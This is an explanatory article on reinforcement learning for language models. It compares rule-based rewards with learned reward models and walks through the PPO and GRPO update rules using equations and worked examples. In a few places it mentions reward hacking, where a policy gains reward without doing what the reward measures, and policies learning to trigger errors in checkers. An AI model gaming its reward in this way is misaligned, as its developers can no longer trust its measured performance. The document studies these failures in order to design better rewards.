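# Rule-based and learned rewards in reinforcement learning for language models, and how PPO and GRPO differ

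## What are rule-based rewards, learned reward models, PPO and GRPO?

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, each action receives a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring actions more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training. They first train a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably follow instructions or complete long calculations. Developers therefore fine-tune it on worked examples, with reinforcement learning, or with both in turn.

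Setting up a reinforcement learning run requires choosing how to score the model's responses and, separately, how to use those scores to update the model. With a rule-based reward, a fixed program computes the score, for instance by comparing the model's answer with a known one. With a learned reward model, a second neural network produces the score, after training on judgements of earlier responses. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) are two common algorithms for updating the model, and each works with either kind of reward. The two choices are easy to mistake for one because the best-known systems paired PPO with learned rewards and GRPO with rules.

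### One training step

Researchers call the model in training the policy. Suppose the prompt is "A coat costs £60 and the shop cuts the price by a quarter. What does it cost now?" The policy writes its response one token at a time, sampling each token from its own probabilities, so its responses to the same prompt vary. Some end in 45, others in 55 or 15. Each response receives a numerical reward. The algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights slightly to raise the probability of the tokens in responses that did better than expected and lower it for those in responses that did worse. The next step uses the updated policy and new prompts. The policy learns only from its own responses and their rewards, without being given a correct solution.

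A raw score carries little information until it is compared with the expected score. Full marks on a question are a strong reason to change the policy if it nearly always gets that question wrong, but no reason if it always gets it right. The algorithm therefore subtracts the expected score, called the baseline, and uses the difference, called the advantage. Many recipes also include a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning.

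*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the training run of a model named DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The run lasted 10,400 steps, and each step used 32 questions with 16 sampled responses to each, for a total of 512 scored responses per update. A response could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and later in the run up to twice that. A single reward at the end of each response has to guide the update for every token in it, and much of the difference between PPO and GRPO is in how they spread that reward across the tokens.

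### Scores from a trained judge

No program can check whether a story is good or an explanation is helpful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead trains a network to predict what people would prefer. The standard example is InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example responses for ordinary fine-tuning and then ranked between four and nine model responses to the same prompt. A ranking of four responses gives 6 pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36, each with one preferred response.

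From these pairs Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters. It started as a fine-tuned language model, but they removed the final layer, which produces words, so that the network takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number. The link between the numbers and the preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score for response *y* to prompt *x*, the probability that a person prefers response *A* to response *B* is

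$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the preference people expressed. The loss on a pair is 1.31 if the network scores the preferred response one point below the other, and 0.31 if it scores it one point above. Over many thousands of pairs, minimising this loss brings the order of the scores into line with the rankings.

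The formula depends only on differences between scores. Adding ten points to every response's score would not change any probability, so the scores have no natural zero and no value that means "correct". Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the contractors' own example responses averaged zero. The scores also order responses only roughly. In a test with contractors whose rankings were not in the training data, the reward models predicted the preferred response about 70% of the time, close to the rate of about 73% at which the contractors agreed with one another.

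A language model can make the judgements instead of people. For the reward model that scored helpfulness in *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers used another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare pairs of responses. They ran each comparison four times, shuffled which response came first, and kept 66,000 pairs on which the averaged verdict was clear.

### Scores from a fixed program

A much simpler method works for the coat question. The prompt tells the policy to put its final answer in a box, and a short program extracts that answer and compares it with the stored answer, 45. The response scores 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Because the program doesn't check the reasoning, a response that works out the discount correctly but then gives 55 by mistake scores 0, and one that reasons badly but reaches 45 by luck scores 1.

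*Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the training of a family of open models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for this kind of set-up. The reward was 10 points for a verifiably correct response and 0 otherwise. The training rewarded correct maths answers and also responses that obeyed explicit constraints in the prompt, with a separate function to check each type of constraint.

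Code can be graded more finely. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list, and there are two tests: the list 3, 1, 2 should give 2, and the list 4, 1, 3, 2 should give 2.5. The reward program extracts the code from the response, compiles it and runs the tests. In the scheme that *Multi-Programming Language Sandbox for LLMs* (2024) adopted from earlier work, code that passes every test gets +1, code that runs but fails a test gets −0.3, code that crashes while running gets −0.6, and code that does not compile gets −1. A function that sorts the list and returns the middle element passes the first test but fails the second, so it gets −0.3. Because the penalties differ, the policy can learn which failures are less serious even while none of its programs work.

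Rules can also check a response's format. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward was the sum of equally weighted accuracy and format scores, with the format score depending on whether the response enclosed its reasoning in the prescribed tags. All rule-based rewards require a reference answer, a set of tests or a property that a program can detect. Competition maths and programming exercises come with these, but most chatbot requests do not.

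### Verifiers and step-by-step scores

Some questions have a known answer that can be worded in many ways. If the reference answer to "Why does ice float?" is that water expands as it freezes, a correct response may share almost no wording with it, and a string comparison will reject it. A model-based verifier handles such cases by giving a language model the question, the reference answer and the response, and having it judge whether the response matches. This is close to using a learned reward model. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a training recipe that used rules for maths problems with a definite result and for programming problems with tests. For questions with free-form reference answers, a trained reward model judged the match. For creative writing, which had no reference answer, the reward model scored the response given only the question. A network therefore counts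 as a verifier when its input includes a reference answer. The reference narrows what the network has to judge, although it can still judge wrongly.

All of these are outcome rewards, which give one score to the finished response. A process reward scores each step of the reasoning. In the failed coat solution, "a quarter of 60 is 15" would score well and "60 minus 15 is 55" badly, so the scores would show which step was wrong. In practice, a process reward for reasoning in ordinary prose needs a learned model, since no simple program can check whether a sentence is a sound step. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried both forms on a model with 1.3 billion parameters and got better results from process rewards. DeepSeek nevertheless used no learned rewards of either form for reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1*. Its stated reasons were reward hacking, in which a policy gains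 reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure, and the resources needed to retrain the reward models.

### From score to update

PPO gets its baseline from a second network, the value model or critic, which trains alongside the policy. At each token, the value model predicts the final reward from the text so far. It might predict 0.9 halfway through a sound solution to the coat problem, but 0.1 just after "60 minus 15 is 55". The drop lets PPO penalize the tokens where the solution went wrong, but only if the value model's predictions are accurate.

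GRPO has no value model. It samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline. If 4 of 16 responses are correct and a correct one scores 1, the average is 0.25, so each correct response is 0.75 above the baseline and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. GRPO then rescales these differences by the spread of scores in the group. With an outcome reward, every token in a response receives the same advantage, whether it belongs to a correct step or a mistaken one. Omitting the value model saves memory, because that model is typically about as large as the policy, but GRPO has to generate a group of responses for each prompt.

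Neither procedure depends on how the score came about, and all four combinations exist:

| Score from | Algorithm | System | Networks in use during training | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | PPO | InstructGPT | policy, reference, value model, reward model | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Learned reward model | GRPO | DeepSeekMath-RL | policy, reference, reward model | Shao and colleagues |
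| Rules | PPO | Tulu 3 | policy, reference, value model | *Tulu 3* |
| Rules | GRPO | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | policy, reference | *DeepSeek-R1* |

Researchers often describe GRPO as reinforcement learning "without a critic", meaning that it has no value model, the network that predicts a response's score while the response is still being generated. The phrase misleads people because in ordinary English a critic evaluates finished work, which in reinforcement learning is the reward model's job. Both networks are language models that output a number, and Ouyang and colleagues started their value model as a copy of their reward model. But the reward model defines what the policy is trained towards, while the value model only helps assign credit within the response. A developer can therefore drop the value model without changing the goal, but dropping the reward model requires another source of scores.

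The mix-up also appears in research papers. *DeepSeek* (2025), a survey of the company's models, presents GRPO as a method that replaces the value model with accuracy and format rewards, but a few lines later describes a reward model scoring the responses. Another survey, *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), lists DeepSeekMath among the systems with verifiable rewards. But the GRPO pseudocode in the DeepSeekMath paper takes a reward model as an input and runs it on every sampled response, and the paper's table of training methods lists "Model", not "Rule", as the source of GRPO's reward.

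### How rules took over from reward models

RLHF was first used on simulated robots and Atari games, then on text summaries, before InstructGPT applied it to instructions of every kind. Contractors preferred responses from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Lambert recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that when ChatGPT made the method famous, it was widely known that OpenAI used a variant of PPO, and many early projects built on that. PPO can also use rewards that don't come from human preferences. *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), published a year before GRPO was introduced, used PPO to train a code generator on a reward that included compiler feedback.

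Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO in February 2024 and gave three reasons for it. A value model takes up memory and computation. It is also hard to train for language, because the reward usually arrives only at the last token while the value model has to be accurate at every token. Finally, comparing responses within a group suits reward models, since these usually learn from comparisons between responses to the same question. This last reason shows that they designed GRPO with learned rewards in mind.

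Shao and colleagues started their main run from a fine-tuned maths model with 7 billion parameters and used about 144,000 questions, with 64 responses to each. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Rules influenced the rewards indirectly, because the reward model was trained on labels determined by whether an answer was correct, and it then scored the policy's responses. Shao and colleagues valued these graded scores because they could scale each update to the size of the reward.

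DeepSeek continued to use GRPO with learned reward models for some months. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (June 2024) could have used pass or fail results from a compiler and test cases directly as rewards, but it trained a reward model on the compiler's results because some problems had too few tests for a pass to mean much. In December, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* called for rules "wherever possible" because they are harder for a policy to exploit. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used only rules for reasoning. It still used learned reward models for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second round of reinforcement learning. The pairing of GRPO with rules therefore came most of a year after GRPO itself, and *Tulu 3* had already combined rules with PPO in November 2024.

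Projects that tried to reproduce DeepSeek's results mostly copied its pairing of GRPO with rule-based rewards. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of these projects, lists many that used GRPO with rewards for accuracy and format. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) was an exception, using PPO with rule-based rewards and no KL penalty. The field has not settled on one combination since. *VASPO* (October 2026) still describes PPO-style methods and GRPO as the common choices for verifiable rewards, and *CodeScaler* (2026) used GRPO with a learned reward model for code.

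### AIME and MATH-500

Comparisons between these methods rely heavily on two maths tests. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a yearly competition for strong school students in which every answer is a number. Researchers name the test by year, as in AIME 2024. MATH-500 is a selection of 500 problems from MATH. It is much easier than AIME. In December 2024, the chat model in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* scored 90.2% on MATH-500 and 39.2% on AIME 2024. Those scores don't reflect what current models can do.

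The way researchers run a test also affects the result. The AIME has few questions, so a lucky or unlucky attempt can noticeably change the score. The DeepSeek-V3 developers therefore averaged 16 attempts at the AIME, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. On MATH-500, they had the model take its most probable token every time, which gives one fixed answer per problem. Average accuracy over single attempts is called pass@1, while pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is right. The two measures can change separately. In the DeepSeekMath experiments, Shao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made correct answers more frequent without raising pass@k.

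AIME and MATH-500 score only the final answer, as does a rule-based maths reward. A policy trained on answer matching is therefore trained on the same criterion these tests use, and neither the reward nor the test score depends on whether the reasoning was sound.

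## How do PPO and GRPO turn a score into a change in the model?

Once every token has an advantage, PPO and GRPO adjust the policy's weights by nearly the same rule, which comes from an older method called the policy gradient. They differ mostly in how they calculate the advantage.

### The policy gradient

Let $x$ be a prompt, $y$ a response and $R(x,y)$ its reward. A policy with weights $\theta$ writes response $y$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Training tries to raise the average reward:

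$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)$$

To do so it needs the gradient $\nabla_\theta J$, which gives the effect on $J$ of a small change in each weight. Nobody can sum over every possible response, so the method rewrites the sum. The gradient of a positive quantity equals the quantity times the gradient of its logarithm, so $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$. Substituting this turns the sum into an average over responses that the policy itself writes:

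$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(x,y) \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for that average, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Each term in the inner sum is the direction in which to move the weights to make one token more likely, and $R$ sets how far to move. Averaging the results over a few sampled responses gives an estimate of the gradient.

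This formula uses only the reward's numerical value, not its gradient, so PPO and GRPO can each work with rewards from an answer matcher, a set of code tests or a neural network.

### Why subtract a baseline?

The estimate is right on average, but a single sample can be far off. Consider a toy policy with one adjustable weight and only two possible responses to the coat question: 45, with probability 0.25, and 55, with probability 0.75. Under the usual formula for turning a weight into a probability, the gradient of the log-probability is 0.75 for the correct response and −0.25 for the wrong one. Multiplying by the reward, less any baseline, gives the update from one sample:

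| Rewards (right, wrong) | Baseline | Update after 45 | Update after 55 | Average update | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | none | 0.75 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.325 |
| 11, 10 | none | 8.25 | −2.5 | 0.1875 | 4.65 |
| 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.217 |
| 11, 10 | 10.25 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.217 |

The average update is the same in every row. But with rewards of 11 and 10, each update strongly favours whichever response the policy happened to write, and these effects cancel only over many samples. Without a baseline, that case needs about 460 times as many samples for an equally reliable average. This matters for learned reward models because their scores have no natural zero.

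The average stays the same because a policy's probabilities for the next token always add up to 1. If $b$ is the baseline, its contribution to the expected update at token $t$ is

$$\sum_{y_t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_{y_t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The proof requires that $b$ not depend on $y_t$, the token whose probability is being adjusted, or on anything that follows from it. $b$ may depend on the prompt and on the tokens already written. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) prove a more general version. They also note that the true advantage, meaning the expected reward after choosing a token minus the expected reward before choosing it, gives almost the lowest variance possible. The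 true advantage is unknown, so PPO and GRPO each have to estimate it.

### PPO's clipped objective

The plain policy gradient allows one update per batch of responses, because the formula averages over the current policy's responses and the update changes the policy. Writing new responses is expensive, so it would help to use each batch several times. But repeated updates on the same batch often change the policy destructively, according to Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, the paper that introduced PPO. Their remedy starts from the ratio between a token's probability now and its probability when the policy wrote the response:

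$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The old policy, $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$, is the one that wrote the batch. Weighting by $\rho_t$ corrects for the fact that the samples came from it. PPO then maximises

$$J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big) \right]$$

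where $A_t$ is the advantage of token $t$, and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest end of the range. A common value for $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. The form above, with its average over tokens, is the one Shao and colleagues print. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, write a plain sum over tokens instead, although they found that popular PPO software does divide by length.

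Suppose a token had probability 0.20 when the policy wrote it, and its advantage is positive. Updates raise its probability until it reaches 0.24, where the ratio is 1.2. Above that, the objective is flat, so the token stops contributing to the gradient. With a negative advantage, the objective becomes flat once the probability falls below 0.16. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms lets the gradient correct changes in the wrong direction. If updates for other tokens have lowered the probability of a token with a positive advantage to 0.14, the unclipped term is smaller, so the gradient still pushes its probability back up.

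Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability ratio beyond the clipping range, but one large step can still carry the ratio well past it. Clipping also limits rare tokens to small increases in probability. A token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient disappears, and Lambert points out that this can slow the learning of important reasoning steps that the policy rarely generates.

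Schulman and colleagues tested the idea on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. The average score was −0.39 with no restraint on the updates, 0.82 with clipping at 0.2, and 0.74 with the best of several versions that used a KL penalty instead.

These results don't show how much clipping matters for language models, which often take few updates per batch. On the first update the old and current policies are identical, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. Shao and colleagues made only one update after each round of sampling, so clipping did nothing in the run that introduced GRPO. *DeepSeek-R1* split each set of 8,192 responses into 16 minibatches, so the policy had changed 15 times before the last one. In the first reinforcement learning stage for the final model, it set $\varepsilon$ to 10, so clipping could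 affect a token only if it had become more than 11 times as likely. According to the paper, a low value cuts off the gradients of many tokens, while a high one risks instability.

### PPO's value model and GAE

PPO takes its advantages from the value model. Let $V_t$ be the model's prediction of the final reward just before the policy writes token $t$. Training reduces the squared error

$$L_V = (V_t - V_t^{\text{target}})^2$$

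where the target is, in the simplest version, the reward that the response went on to receive. If a quarter of the responses with a certain opening receive 1 and the rest receive 0, then 0.25 is the prediction with the lowest average error. Under a pass-or-fail rule, a well-trained value model therefore estimates the chance of success from each point in the response.

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues developed in the 2015 paper to teach simulated robots to walk, turns these predictions into advantages. It starts with the change in prediction at each token:

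$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward that arrives at token $t$. Leaving aside the KL penalty, it is zero everywhere except at the last token, where it equals $R$. After the last token there is nothing left to predict, so the next value is zero. The discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks rewards that arrive later. Language model developers nearly always set it to 1, since the reward judges the response as a whole and there is no reason to give its early tokens less credit. The advantage adds up the present change and all later ones, with weights that shrink at a rate set by $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1:

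$$A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

At $\lambda = 0$, the advantage estimate uses only the immediate change in the value model's prediction. It has little noise, but errors in the value model bias it. At $\lambda = 1$, the estimate also counts every later change in full, including the final difference between the reward and the last prediction. It gives the right gradient on average even if the value model is poor, but it is noisier because the outcome also depends on every random choice the policy made afterwards. Schulman and colleagues regard bias as worse than noise, because more samples reduce noise, while a biased estimate can lead to a poor policy even with unlimited samples. Values in between are a compromise, and Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default for language models.

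### GRPO's objective

GRPO keeps PPO's ratio and clipping but replaces the value model with a group of $G$ responses, $y_1$ to $y_G$, to the same prompt. In the token-level form from Shao and colleagues, response $y_i$ contributes

$$J_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \big( M_{i,t} - \beta D_{i,t} \big)$$

and GRPO maximises the expected average of $J_1$ to $J_G$. Here $M_{i,t}$ is the minimum from PPO's objective, calculated for token $t$ of response $i$ with that token's ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ and advantage $\hat{A}_{i,t}$. The last term is the KL penalty: $D_{i,t}$ measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model at that token, and $\beta$ sets how much this costs. With an outcome reward, the advantage is

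$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where $R_i$ is the reward for response $i$, mean($R$) is the average of the group's $G$ rewards, and std($R$) is their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. The right-hand side does not contain $t$, so the value is the same for every token. With process rewards it varies within a response: Shao and colleagues standardise the scores of all the steps in the group and give each token the sum of the scores for the steps that end at or after it.

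*DeepSeek-R1* prints a different formula. It has no average over tokens, and its ratio compares the probabilities of whole responses:

$$\frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \left( \min\left( \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_i \mid x)} A_i,\; \text{clip}\left( \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_i \mid x)}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon \right) A_i \right) - \beta D_i \right)$$

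The printed formula, taken literally, would behave quite differently over several updates. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 0.1% more likely, no token's ratio comes near 1.2, but the ratio for the whole response is about 2.7. The developers remark that low clip values cut off the gradients of many tokens, which suggests that their software clipped each token separately and that the printed formula is shorthand. The formula also doesn't divide by length, which changes how much weight long responses get and is relevant to why responses grow during training.

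### Eight responses to one question

Suppose the policy writes eight responses to the coat question, and the answer matcher gives two of them a score of 1 and the other six a score of 0. The mean score is 0.25, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. GRPO gives each token in the two correct responses an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each token in the six wrong ones −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight responses' advantages add up to zero. Some software, including Lambert's example code, divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$ when it calculates the standard deviation, which gives 0.463 and advantages of +1.62 and −0.54.

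The PPO example uses one of the correct responses and assumes it consists of just five tokens: 60, −, 15, =, 45. The value model's predictions, in the second column of this table, are invented. They start at 0.25, which happens to match the group's success rate, and rise sharply once the policy has written 15, the correct discount.

| Token | Prediction before it, $V_t$ | Change, $\delta_t$ | PPO, $\lambda = 1$ | PPO, $\lambda = 0.95$ | GRPO |
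|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.73 |
| − | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 1.73 |
| 15 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 1.73 |
| = | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 1.73 |
| 45 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.73 |

The PPO columns are easiest to fill in from the bottom. The last token's advantage is 1 − 0.85 = 0.15. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the token before it gets 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.15 = 0.19, the one before that gets 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.1925 = 0.58, and the same step repeats up to the first token. At $\lambda = 1$, the factor of 0.95 disappears, and the advantages above the last token are 0.20, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.75. The two columns are close because the response is short. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the final reward has a weight of only $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%, at a token 100 places before the end, which is a large part of PPO's difficulty with long reasoning.

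PPO pushes hardest on the tokens the model wrote while success was still in doubt, and changes little once the answer was nearly certain. GRPO gives the equals sign and the discount the same advantage. But PPO's per-token credit is less precise than it may look. At $\lambda = 1$, the opening 60 gets the largest advantage because it also gets credit for everything that went well after it, even though 15 raised the prediction the most.

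Suppose that one of the wrong responses starts with the same four tokens but ends in 55. At $\lambda = 1$, the advantages are −0.25, −0.30, −0.40, −0.80 and −0.85. The mistake gets the largest penalty, but the harmless equals sign before it gets one nearly as large. If 85% of responses with the same first four tokens end correctly, the equals sign's advantages over many responses average out to a small positive number, as they should. At $\lambda = 0$, the equals sign gets an advantage of 0.05 from this one response, provided that the predictions are right.

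### PPO with λ at 1

The $\lambda = 1$ column is simply 1 minus the prediction. This holds for any response. With $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ both at 1 and the reward arriving at the last of $T$ tokens, the sum in GAE becomes

$$A_t = (V_{t+1} - V_t) + (V_{t+2} - V_{t+1}) + \dots + (R - V_T) = R - V_t$$

Each prediction after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. PPO's advantage is then the final reward minus a baseline, as in GRPO:

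$$A_t^{\text{PPO}} = R_i - V_t \qquad\qquad \hat{A}_{i,t}^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

So with $\lambda = 1$ and no KL penalty, PPO and GRPO differ mainly in the baseline and the scaling. If the value model predicted the question's success rate at every token, whatever the response so far, PPO's advantages would match GRPO's advantages before scaling, apart from the sampling error in the group average.

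Many PPO programs also rescale advantages, but with the mean and standard deviation of the whole batch. GRPO divides by a separate standard deviation for each question, which changes how much weight different questions get. Liu and colleagues show that without this division and the division by response length, GRPO becomes PPO's objective with a simple average as the baseline. DeepSeek's comparison fits this account, since PPO came close to GRPO once the developers set $\lambda$ to 1.

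### GRPO and the leave-one-out estimate

GRPO's baseline breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the token it helps to adjust. The group average includes the response's own reward, so a token that makes the response correct also raises the baseline for that response. One fix is to compare each response's reward with the average reward of the others only. This method is called REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), after the basic policy gradient algorithm, REINFORCE. *Back to Basics* (2024) used RLOO for learning from human feedback. It credits the estimator to Kool and colleagues in 2019 and likens the average of the other responses' rewards to a value function with no parameters.

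It turns out that the repair changes very little. Let $\bar{R}$ be the average of all $G$ rewards. The other responses' rewards add up to $G\bar{R} - R_i$, so

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{G\bar{R} - R_i}{G-1} = \frac{(G-1)R_i - G\bar{R} + R_i}{G-1} = \frac{G}{G-1}\,(R_i - \bar{R})$$

The leave-one-out advantage is GRPO's mean-centred reward multiplied by $G/(G-1)$. In the group of eight, when a response is correct, one of the other seven is also correct, so its advantage is 1 − 1/7 = 0.857, which is 8/7 of 0.75. When a response is wrong, two of the other seven are correct, so its advantage is 0 − 2/7 = −0.286, which is 8/7 of −0.25.

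*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the mathematics, describes the leave-one-out estimate as unbiased. Including a response's own reward in the average therefore shrinks the expected update by one-eighth in a group of eight and by 1/64 in a group of 64, without changing its direction. A slightly higher learning rate would make up for this. The two methods are equivalent in this way only for the mean-centred reward, because GRPO also divides that reward by the standard deviation, which differs from question to question.

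### Where each algorithm puts the KL penalty

Clipping compares the policy with the version that wrote the current batch, so it limits change over a few updates. The KL penalty compares it with the reference model, and limits change over the whole run or a long stretch of it. PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token:

$$r_t = (\text{score, at the last token only}) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

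The penalty then passes through GAE with the rest of the reward. The value model learns to predict the score minus the penalties still to come, and a token's advantage includes the penalties for later tokens as well as its own. GRPO leaves the reward alone and subtracts the penalty directly in the objective, where each token is charged only for its own divergence. The measure that Shao and colleagues chose is

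$$D_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})} - 1$$

PPO's log-ratio is positive on average but can be negative for a single token, while GRPO's measure is never negative. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.4, PPO's log-ratio is 0.223 and GRPO's measure is 0.023. If the probabilities are swapped, PPO's log-ratio is −0.223, which acts as a small bonus, and GRPO's measure is 0.027.

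The placement of the penalty may affect the length of responses. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.05 and the log-ratio averages 0.01 per token. PPO then subtracts a total of 0.1 from the reward if a correct response has 200 tokens, but 1.0, the entire reward, if it has 2,000. In GRPO's token-level form, the penalty is an average over the response and does not grow with length. *DeepSeek-R1* similarly argues that PPO's penalty may discourage long responses. Its own training used a weak penalty, with $\beta$ at 0.001 compared with 0.04 for Shao and colleagues, and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps so that the reference would not restrict the policy over a long run.

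Neither PPO nor GRPO requires its usual placement of the KL penalty, and software exists for both placements. Training with rule-based rewards often omits the penalty altogether. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which a learned reward model is accurate, and that an answer matcher doesn't need this because its accuracy isn't limited to a particular kind of text.

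### Memory and sampled responses

If each network has 7 billion parameters, PPO with rule-based rewards and a KL penalty keeps 21 billion parameters in memory for the policy, reference model and value model. GRPO has no value model, so it keeps 14 billion, or 7 billion without the penalty. A learned reward model adds 7 billion to either. The difference in memory between PPO and GRPO is larger than the difference in parameters, because PPO trains the value model and must also store its gradients and the optimiser's running averages. The reference and reward models don't need this extra memory because they are only run, not trained.

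GRPO has to sample several responses to each prompt, whereas PPO can learn from just one. In a group of one, the response's reward would equal the group average, so its advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from it. Small groups also give unreliable baselines. If the policy's true success rate on a question is 0.25, the average reward in a group of eight will typically be off by about 0.15, compared with 0.11 for 16 responses and 0.05 for 64.

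Each additional response in a GRPO group contributes to the update, but sampling several responses per question reduces the variety of prompts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 512 responses per update covered 32 questions, while PPO with one response per prompt could have covered 512. Larger groups give GRPO a steadier baseline but leave room for fewer questions, unless the developer generates more responses. This can add a lot of training time for reasoning models. Lambert describes answers of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens or more, at which length generating text takes far more of the training time than updating the weights.

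## How do rule-based rewards and learned reward models go wrong?

PPO and GRPO raise the probability of whatever scores well, including responses that score well by mistake. A false positive rewards a bad response, and a false negative fails to reward a good one. Programs that match maths answers to a reference mostly produce false negatives, while weak code tests and language models acting as judges mostly produce false positives. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors and concludes that the damage depends less on how often a reward is wrong than on whether the policy can learn to trigger the error.

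### Correct answers rejected for their form

The answer to the coat question is 45, but a policy may write "£45.00", "45 pounds" or "45" with a full stop after it. A program that compares each answer with "45" character by character rejects all three. Real answer checkers first strip symbols and convert expressions to a standard form, but nobody can write a rule for every form an answer might take.

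*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three widely used checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model. It used GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference, which agreed closely with human graders on a sample of 1,000. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers rejected 14% of the correct answers on average, and up to 22% on a harder set of problems. They reject a larger share of correct answers as the policy improves, because stronger models solve problems with more complicated answers, which are harder to match.

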